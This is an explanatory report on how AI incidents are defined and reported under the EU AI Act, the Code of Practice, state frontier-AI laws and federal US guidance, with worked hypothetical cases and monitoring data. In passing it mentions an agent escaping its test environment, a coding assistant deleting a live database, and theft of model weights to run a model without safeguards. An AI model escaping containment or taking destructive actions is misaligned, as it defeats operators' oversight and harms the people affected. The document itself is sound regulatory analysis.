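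A human's decision to act on a system's output doesn't break the causal chain. If it did, providers would rarely have anything to report, because most high-risk systems advise a human. But the Commission requires that the system was used for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that the incident wasn't due to users' unexpected errors. An incident can therefore count if a doctor trusts a wrong result from a scanner designed for chest images. It may not count if the doctor gave the scanner photographs of a rash, although a provider could probably have foreseen some odd uses. I expect providers and regulators to argue about this boundary more than about the basic test.

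### What counts as "serious"

The threshold for serious harm to health is fairly low. Such harm includes life-threatening illness, but also temporary impairment of a body function, a longer hospital stay, and medical treatment needed to prevent a lasting injury. A serious psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from significant activities of daily life.

For critical infrastructure, the disruption must be both serious and irreversible, a much harder test to meet. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include contaminated water, a power substation that would take years to replace, and essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. If the coding assistant in the earlier example deletes an agency's live database and the agency restores everything from a backup, the disruption is reversible and doesn't qualify. It probably does qualify if the database was a civil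 registry with no usable backup. If it's still unclear at the reporting deadline whether the disruption is irreversible, the Commission wants an initial report anyway.

Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. Cultural value and effects on people's livelihoods also matter. The cost isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. Taken literally, this test could make a ruined household appliance reportable. In a footnote, the Commission asks providers to consider the scale of harm and its monetary value, which may rule out such trivial cases. Either way, the test covers far smaller losses than the $1 billion in the state laws. For environmental damage, the Commission borrows criteria from existing EU law, including how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

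The Commission departs furthest from the Act's literal text on fundamental rights. Although the Act doesn't say that infringements of these rights must be "serious", the Commission argues that the reporting duty as a whole concerns serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action. It would therefore limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". Examples are a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds.

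In one of the Commission's examples of indirect causation, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable and the lender then refuses them a loan. Despite the causal link, the provider probably wouldn't have to report this, because a single refusal is not large-scale. The narrow reading keeps the number of reports manageable, but the provider may have no duty to report anything until it discovers a pattern.

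Some serious incidents also fall outside the Act's reporting duty because other rules already cover them. Providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, report only rights infringements under the Act. The same applies to providers of listed systems in infrastructure and finance where equivalent EU reporting rules apply. The Commission gives the example of a system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and systematically chooses poorer areas because it uses a proxy for household income. The provider would have to report the discrimination under the AI Act, even though the loss of power falls under the infrastructure rules.

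All of this comes from draft guidance, which the European Commission published on 26 September 2025 and opened to comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028. Companies can use the draft as a guide to the Commission's thinking, but the final version may not keep the 5 percent figure or the large-scale test.

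### Three invented events

The differences are easier to see in concrete cases. The answers below are interpretations of the definitions, and a regulator or database editor could disagree with some of them.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Probably a hazard, not an incident | Arguable, as near harm | Not under the draft guidance, which leaves general models to separate rules | No |
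| A hospital tool ranks a patient as less urgent than they are, treatment comes late and the patient dies | Yes, and a serious one | Yes | Yes, but not reportable under the Act if the tool is a medical device | Almost certainly not |
| A chatbot shows one customer's records to another customer | Yes, but probably not a serious one | Yes | Probably not | No |

The row on theft is the most surprising, because a government would presumably want to know about a theft before anyone gets hurt. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Yet the states' item on weights applies only once someone has died or been injured. The OECD's definition doesn't fit well either, because the thieves' break-in isn't obviously the development, use or malfunction of an AI system.

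The OECD, the database and the EU all treat the death in the hospital as an incident, even though the doctor relied on the ranking, because all three accept an indirect cause. If the tool is a medical device, its maker's duty to report the death comes from the medical-device rules. The state laws would not cover the death, because the tool probably doesn't run on a frontier model, a bad ranking isn't clearly a loss of control, and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

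The leak probably breaches data protection law, which is enough to meet the OECD definition. Under the EU Act, most customer-service chatbots aren't high-risk systems. Even if this one were, a leak of one customer's records wouldn't meet the large-scale test. The company may still have to notify someone, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has its own rules for personal data breaches. A "no" in the table therefore means only that the event doesn't meet that particular definition.

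### When does an incident begin and end?

Every definition depends on being able to tell one incident from the next. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because nobody has settled when a single AI incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

Suppose a developer releases a faulty update to a model in March. A hospital tool built on the model starts to rank patients wrongly in April, a patient dies in May, and the hospital connects the death to the tool in July. Any of these events could be the start of the incident. An engineer looking for the cause would choose March, but under the EU definition there is no serious incident until the death. The end is just as unclear. The developer might repair the model in August while patients who missed treatment in June are still getting worse.

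California's reporting form must include "the date of the critical safety incident", but an incident can have more than one relevant date. An investigator who starts from the date of the death could examine the wrong version of the model. If thieves copy a model's weights in January and use them to injure someone in June, the theft becomes a reportable critical safety incident only in June, and it has no clear end while the thieves keep their copy.

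### Is a repeated fault one incident or many?

The same model can run in thousands of products, so one fault can do harm in many places. The fault could count as one incident because it has one cause, as one per deployment, or as one per person harmed. Counting by cause is the most useful for whoever has to repair the model, while counting by person gives a better measure of the harm.

Under the state laws, how incidents are counted can decide whether a developer has to report, because the threshold for catastrophic risk applies to "a single incident". Suppose a frontier model, running without supervision, attacks 30 companies through the same flaw and costs each of them $40 million. If the attacks count as one incident, the damage is $1.2 billion and the developer must report it. If each attack is a separate incident, all of them fall far below the threshold, and with nobody injured the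 developer might not have to report any. The common cause is a good argument for treating the attacks as one incident, but the laws don't define "a single incident".

In the EU, the difficulty is mostly in deciding which infringements of rights count. A single death linked to a high-risk system meets the definition, but discrimination counts only on a large scale. The European Commission doesn't say whether to measure scale within one deployment or across all of them. If 20 banks use the same credit-scoring model and each wrongly rejects a handful of applicants from one district, no bank sees a large-scale infringement, though the provider might if it combined their records.

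The Act calls some harms that spread across borders "widespread infringements". One version of the term covers the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. In the Commission's view, such an infringement must also be a serious incident before the reporting duty applies, so the term can shorten the deadline but can't make a collection of minor events reportable. Providers report to the authorities of the country where an incident occurred, so a fault that causes deaths in five countries could lead to reports to five national authorities, each of which must notify the Commission. Commission staff would then have to recognise that the reports concern the same fault.

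The choice of how to count incidents will also affect the published figures. California's law requires an annual summary of critical safety incidents from 2027, and New York's from 2028. Both states require reports to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the number of deployments or people affected. Unless the state offices set a rule for counting, one developer could file a single report for a fault that another would report 30 times.

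## What must developers of the most capable models report?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, but developers will face different deadlines in each state and must report to different offices. The EU imposes its own duties on developers of the most capable general models, with deadlines as short as two days. The US federal government has published advice, collected promises and demanded immediate disclosure, but it hasn't specified a penalty for developers that don't disclose incidents.

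### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model (a "frontier developer") to report incidents, however small the company. Some of the law's other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A bank or hospital that uses somebody else's frontier model has no duty to report under SB 53, even if its staff noticed the incident first.

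The developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. The reporting section, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, doesn't specify how certain the developer must be that an incident has occurred before it counts as discovered. For example, a machine running on a frontier model might injure a worker, and the developer might need three weeks to establish that it had lost control of the model. A cautious lawyer would count the 15 days from the first serious suspicion, but another could argue that they begin when the investigation ends.

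When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an authority that can deal with the danger, such as the police. Developers would be unwise to treat this warning as a substitute for the report to the state. The wording is somewhat unclear, but *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the matching provision in Illinois as a separate notification.

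The report can be brief. California asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to say what caused the event, which version of the model was involved or how the problem was fixed. That is reasonable for a first notice, when the developer may know little. A developer that learns more may file an amended report, but California never requires a fuller account.

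Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can use the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

Few people will see the reports, because California's public records law doesn't apply to them. Cal OES or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Other developers aren't on that list, so a company whose model shares a reported flaw would have to hear about it informally or wait for the state's annual summary, which leaves out names.

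*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that a large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a trivial sum. Frontier developers below the line have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision doesn't cover them.

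### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same kind of developer, but only for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there. Large frontier developers must also file a statement with the state, renew it every two years, name three people officials can contact, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

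The statute, as published in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either determining that one has occurred or knowing enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Summaries of the law, including KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), give the 72-hour deadline without explaining when it starts to run.

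These moments can be days apart. A developer's engineers might have convincing logs by Monday, while a committee formally concludes a week later that the event was a critical safety incident. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether the report is due on the Thursday of the first week, counting from reasonable belief, or a week after that, counting from the determination.

It is more sensible to read the deadline as running from the earlier date. If developers could always wait for their own determination, the words about reasonable belief would have no effect, and a company could postpone its deadline by delaying that determination. The state could settle the question by regulation, since the law gives rulemaking power to the new office that will administer it, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

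That office, within the Department of Financial Services, will also receive the reports. The required contents and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger are the same as in California. The office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion. It may consider trade secrets and national security before doing so, whereas Californian officials must. It must also consider sending reports to New York's attorney general. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's freedom of information law, even from another agency that holds a copy.

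The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers can be fined. The version of the Act published by the New York State Senate gives private parties no right to sue over violations, including failures to report.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. It covers the same developers and also gives them 72 hours to report, but the period has a single starting point. It begins when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding.

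The developer must report to the Illinois attorney general and, at the same time, to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. This is a useful difference from New York, because the attorney general, who can sue over late reports, gets every report directly. The required contents and the 24-hour rule follow California's model. The reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act, but either office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The first annual summary is due by 1 January 2029. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's and again apply only to large frontier developers.

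From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that neither of the other states has. In the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks but not its section on reporting, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow it. An auditor should therefore notice if a company has no working method of finding incidents.

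The reporting deadlines in all three states depend on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

### Quarterly summaries and the federal option

Large frontier developers in all three states must also report even when there has been no incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California the developer can choose the other schedule itself, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

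These summaries could be the only official notice of trouble with an unreleased model, because an event that injures nobody rarely meets the definition of a critical safety incident. But they are a weak substitute for incident reports. A company could accurately summarise its view of a risk without mentioning the event that changed that view.

Developers may eventually be able to satisfy the states by following a federal standard. Each law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that opts in fulfills its state reporting duty by meeting the federal standard, and violates state law if it fails to do so. A voluntary federal document could therefore become enforceable against a company that chose to rely on it. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each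 report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

The federal government could also try to weaken the state laws. In December 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14365 to limit "onerous and excessive" state rules on AI. KPMG wrote in August 2026 that it wasn't yet clear whether anyone would use the order to challenge these three laws.

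### Article 55 and the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general models. A model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations normally falls into this category, unless the European AI Office grants an exemption. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the EU rules can cover models that the three state laws do not, and they apply regardless of the provider's revenue.

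Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to track serious incidents, document them, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Article doesn't set a number of days.

The numbers come from Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duty is mandatory. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies bound by the Code's safety and security chapter, and Meta among those that declined to sign. Meta must use other adequate means to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information, because officials will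 know less about how they work.

Commitment 9 requires signatories to look for incidents as well as report them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must monitor outside sources such as press coverage, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, downstream developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. Not knowing about an incident is therefore a weaker excuse than it is under the state laws. A developer that overlooked a widely reported accident involving its model might have to explain why its monitoring failed.

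Once a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, the time it has for a first report depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

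Developers have more time to report a death than a computer breach. One plausible reason is that stolen weights or a failing power grid can cause further harm within hours, which officials can still act to limit. A death may also take longer to connect to a model.

Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only after someone has died or been hurt. The Code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches closes this gap for signatories, who must report a serious theft within five days even if nobody has been harmed. A company outside the Code may not have the same duty. A theft of weights may at first cause none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, so the company could argue that Article 55 doesn't yet require a report.

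The Code requires far more detail than the states' short statement. A signatory must set out the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's part in it. It must also analyse the root cause and describe the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. Few companies could do all of this in two days, so the Code spreads the work over several reports. While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, and the signatory must keep its records for at least five years. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports.

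The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what providers submit, including trade secrets. As in the American states, another developer with the same weakness has no right to read the report.

Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum fine in any of the three states for one unreported incident. The fine is for breaking the Act, not the Code, but a signatory that missed the Code's deadline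 would struggle to show that it had reported without undue delay, as the Act requires.

### What the US federal government asks for

Congress hasn't required AI developers to report incidents by law. In early September 2026, the administration's framework for examining frontier models before release had no public standard for incident reporting either, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The administration has since added an accord with companies, a demand from its AI task force and a set of recommended practices.

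The heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary, though Trump has called the Accord "morally binding". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on it.

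The task force made its demand on 9 October, after Anthropic told the government about the visa applications and the false police tip. "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models," its leaders wrote, calling the process "not optional". They also called on companies to repair the harm and work with the owners of affected systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which applies to every AI company.

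The reporting requirement has very little legal basis. The statement cites no statute. It doesn't define an incident, name an office to receive reports or list what a report must contain, and Curi and colleagues note that it leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. Task force members discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

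Companies nevertheless have practical reasons to comply. The task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which already polices deceptive business conduct, and a senior official at the Pentagon, a large buyer of AI. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, reports that the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If agencies follow that advice, companies would have an incentive to report beyond the vague threat they face for staying silent. The recommendation itself, however, does not give companies a safe harbour they could rely on in court.

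The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October. It recommends ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Three of them concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. All ten are voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

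The document is not binding, but it defines incidents much more broadly than the state laws do. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt and it happens entirely inside the company during training or testing. The document also defines near misses, which the state laws leave out. If an agent broke out of its test environment and did no damage, that would be a control incident, but probably not a critical safety incident in California.

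The definition of a control incident is narrower in one respect, because it excludes misbehavior that an attacker causes through prompt injection. The agencies treat the agent in these cases as having followed instructions, and they leave such events to ordinary cybersecurity rules. A company using the document would need to know why an agent misbehaved before it could classify the event, and that can be hard to establish in the first few days.

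The agencies also recommend that companies decide in advance how to score the severity of incidents, practise their response, and give outsiders a way to report problems. They list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company must devise its own scale. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced further plans in November, including updating NIST's general guide to responding to cyber incidents and working on how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

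### A stolen model in March 2027

A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines apply together. A developer with several billion dollars in annual revenue operates in all three states, offers its models in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that thieves have copied the weights of a frontier model. The same morning, police give the company convincing evidence that the thieves used the model to disable the safety controls at a chemical plant, leaving a worker with serious burns.

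| Report | Recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the White House task force demands | Federal government, those affected and the public | "Immediately", so 1 March |
| Warning of imminent danger, in all three states | Police or another suitable authority | 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March |
| New York's incident report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
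| Illinois's incident report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| EU report on the cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Saturday 6 March |
| EU report on the worker's injury | AI Office | Tuesday 16 March |
| California's incident report | Cal OES | Tuesday 16 March |
| EU update, if the case is still open | AI Office | Saturday 3 April, then at least every four weeks |
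| EU final report | AI Office | Within 60 days of resolution |

The EU and California dates exclude the day of discovery. The date for the first EU update is based on the company filing its first report on 6 March, so filing earlier would make the update due earlier. Since 6 March is a Saturday, a prudent company would file on Friday 5 March, and could describe the worker's injury in the same report.

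The company must give the 24-hour warning only if the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The burns alone don't meet that test, because they have already happened. But the thieves still have the model and have shown that they will use it to cause harm, so the company should probably assume the rule applies.

The voluntary federal practices fit this case badly. Human thieves stole the weights and directed the model, so the agencies would class the theft as a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. The task force's demand is broad enough to cover the theft. The task force's 120 days to settle the government's approach to AI end on 12 February 2027, so a federal reporting channel may exist by then.

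If the worker had died, the EU deadline for reporting that harm would be earlier, on 11 March, but the state deadlines would not change. If the police recovered every copy of the weights on 30 April and the company closed the case that day, its final report to the AI Office would be due by 29 June, but it would not have to send one to the three states.

The order of events matters even more than the severity of the injury. Suppose the company discovers the theft on 1 March but learns only on 10 June that someone has used the model to hurt a person. The EU report on the breach is due on 6 March. Under the state laws, the theft doesn't become a critical safety incident until the injury, so the reports to New York and Illinois are due on 13 June and the one to California on 25 June. European officials would have known about the theft for more than three months before any state report was due.

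## What must deployers and makers of high-risk systems do?

The rules for the most capable models apply to few companies. Many more organisations build or use high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and lending, and the EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for them. Article 26 requires deployers to tell the provider, usually the system's maker, about serious incidents, and Article 73 requires the provider to report them to the authorities.

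### The provider's duty under Article 73

A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026, also sets outer limits that depend on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement (roughly, the same unlawful harm to people in several member states)
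- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

These reporting deadlines run from awareness of the incident, even if its cause is unproven. After a death, a suspected link to the system is enough to require a report, so the maker of a system that ranks emergency calls, for example, can't wait for the inquest before reporting.

The Act is less clear about whose awareness counts, because it refers to when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the reporting period can start when a customer becomes aware, a provider that hears from the customer on day 12 has three days left. In its draft guidance, the European Commission mostly counts from the provider's awareness, but it mentions both parties when it discusses infrastructure. A careful provider would assume the earlier date.

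The provider can send an incomplete report and add the rest later. The Commission's draft form has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The provider sends the report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where the incident occurred, the Commission would use the deployer's place of business.

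After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. But it must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later analysis of the causes. The Commission reads "altering" broadly to include updating software or changing the configuration of a component involved in the incident, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files. The provider can do these things once it has told the authorities.

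The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can go as far as a recall. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts, and must pass cases about fundamental rights to the public bodies that protect those rights.

### The deployer's duty under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider hasn't answered within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties under Article 73. That could be a heavy burden for a small recruitment agency, for example, which would have to investigate software it can't inspect. It could probably do little more than send an initial report and save its records.

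Deployers also have a duty that can apply before any harm occurs. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the authority and either the provider or the distributor. A regulator can therefore hear about a near miss from a deployer, even though the definition of a serious incident excludes near misses.

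Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can satisfy the duty to monitor by following their sector's governance rules. The wording refers only to monitoring, so these institutions probably still have to tell the provider about an incident.

### Have these duties started?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delayed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and toys. Law firms' summaries, including one by Paul, Weiss, say that high-risk obligations in general were delayed, which could give the impression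 that incident reporting was delayed too.

The Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not formally delay Article 73. It delays only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 26 is in Section 3, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the Omnibus didn't delay began to apply on 2 August 2026. A reference site for the Act therefore lists August 2026 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and the two later dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

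In practice, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to yet. It binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those the Omnibus delayed. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the delayed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system on sale today falls into that group. The most natural reading is that nobody has a clear duty to report under Article 73 before 2 December 2027, although the Omnibus doesn't state this directly.

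Under the exemption, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it indefinitely without reporting incidents, provided it does not change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also stopped Article 73 from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Its draft guidance, which predates the change, still lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers.

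### Which reports go to the AI Office?

Before the Omnibus, all reports under Article 73 went to national authorities. Two groups of providers will now report to the European AI Office instead: those that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, and those whose systems are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this change among the ways the Omnibus centralises enforcement.

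The deadlines stay the same. For systems built on a company's own model, the Omnibus makes exceptions for critical infrastructure, regulated products, the administration of justice, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, and national authorities will continue to receive the reports in these cases.

The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the incident happened. If an Irish company's hiring tool discriminates against applicants in Poland, the Polish authority might first hear of it from the Polish employer, because deployers outside the provider's corporate group remain under national supervision.

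Providers that report to the AI Office also face clearer penalties. The Act's main list of breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover includes Article 26 but not Article 73. A deployer that fails to tell the provider can therefore be fined up to that amount, while the penalty for a provider's late report normally depends on national law. The Omnibus lets the AI Office impose fines up to the same limit for breaches of any applicable provision, including those not on the list.

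### Overlap with other reporting rules

Banks, hospital suppliers and power companies already report some incidents under other EU laws. Where such rules apply, the Act often limits reporting under Article 73 to infringements of fundamental rights, but it doesn't create a shared form or a single office for all reports.

| Other EU rules | What those rules cover | What remains under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
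| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for finance | Major computer incidents | Infringements of fundamental rights |
| Medical-device regulations | Deaths and injuries linked to devices | Infringements of fundamental rights |
| Critical Entities Resilience and NIS2 directives, for essential services | Significant disruptions and security incidents | Infringements of fundamental rights |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data breaches | No reduction, so a company may owe both reports |
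| Cyber Resilience Act, for digital products | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Not yet settled |

In finance, A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples of what firms must still report under the AI Act. A bank may have to report a day-long failure of its credit-scoring computers under DORA, but it reports under the AI Act if the computers work perfectly and score one ethnic group unfairly.

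The other regimes often set shorter deadlines. Under NIS2, a company sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. A cyberattack on a high-risk system could lead to a NIS2 warning, a GDPR notice about stolen data, and an AI Act report about harm to people's rights, each with its own deadline.

The narrowing may also leave gaps. For Annex III systems, it applies if the provider is subject to equivalent rules, even if those rules don't cover the particular event. A bank's AI system could seriously harm a customer's property without any computer incident that DORA covers, and it seems nobody would then have to report the harm.

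The rules for infrastructure are more confusing. A power company, which is subject to the infrastructure directives, often buys its AI from a supplier, which is subject to Article 73 of the AI Act. The Act narrows the reporting duty only for providers that are subject to equivalent rules, but the Commission's draft narrows it for all the AI systems that Annex III lists for infrastructure. On that reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure failures would rarely apply. Elsewhere in the draft, however, the Commission treats an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act. It has promised to explain the overlaps later.

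### What a company needs in order to report

The Act requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system so that they can find incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of this system as one for collecting and reviewing experience from an AI system's use to find problems that need correcting. The Commission was due to write a binding template for the monitoring plan, but under the Omnibus it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules begin.

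Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers usually divide automated monitoring into three layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower software examines what the filters flag more closely, and periodic reviews of the combined logs look for patterns that neither would catch. A person has to check the alerts from each layer, so more sensitive monitoring finds more incidents but also wastes more staff time.

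The best available figures on how much automated monitoring misses come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared every closed generative AI incident in the company's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, hundreds of thousands in all, with an equal number from its other cloud services. An incident counted as generative AI if it involved a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in its title. People, including engineers and customers, raised 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of the others.

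One likely reason is that the services were new. Almost half of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents they detected, compared with 74 in other services. Even so, 11 percent of the incidents monitors raised in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8 percent in other services.

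The study covers one company and ends in early 2024, so the share may well have changed. Most of the incidents were also ordinary reliability problems. Among the severe cases the researchers read in detail, about half involved poor performance and 36 percent involved failed deployments. Only 14.5 percent involved a model that ran normally but returned bad output, and users often had to report those. Unfair credit scores would be even harder for a monitor to catch, because the service would still respond quickly and the scores would look like any others. The 38.3 percent figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for serious incidents under the Act, but it is a good reason to have a working complaints channel.

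Complaints also need to reach the right people quickly. At Microsoft, staff had to pass 14.3 percent of the human-reported generative AI incidents to another team, compared with about 9 percent of those from monitors. Customers who have been treated unfairly will rarely use the words "serious incident", and if a complaint spends two days with the wrong department, that is already longer than the 24 hours the Commission would give a deployer. Companies need someone with the authority to decide whether a complaint might be reportable, and a record of when each person learned what.

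Preserving evidence may be the hardest part, because it conflicts with good engineering habits. Chen and colleagues found that engineers ended only 7.6 percent of the severe generative AI incidents by fixing code. They more often returned to an earlier version (15.2 percent) or changed the configuration (13 percent), mainly because these repairs are quicker. Both are the kind of change the Commission wants to hear about before it is made. A company can reduce the conflict by saving a copy of the logs, settings and model version before anyone changes the system, and by keeping a short notice to the authority ready to send.

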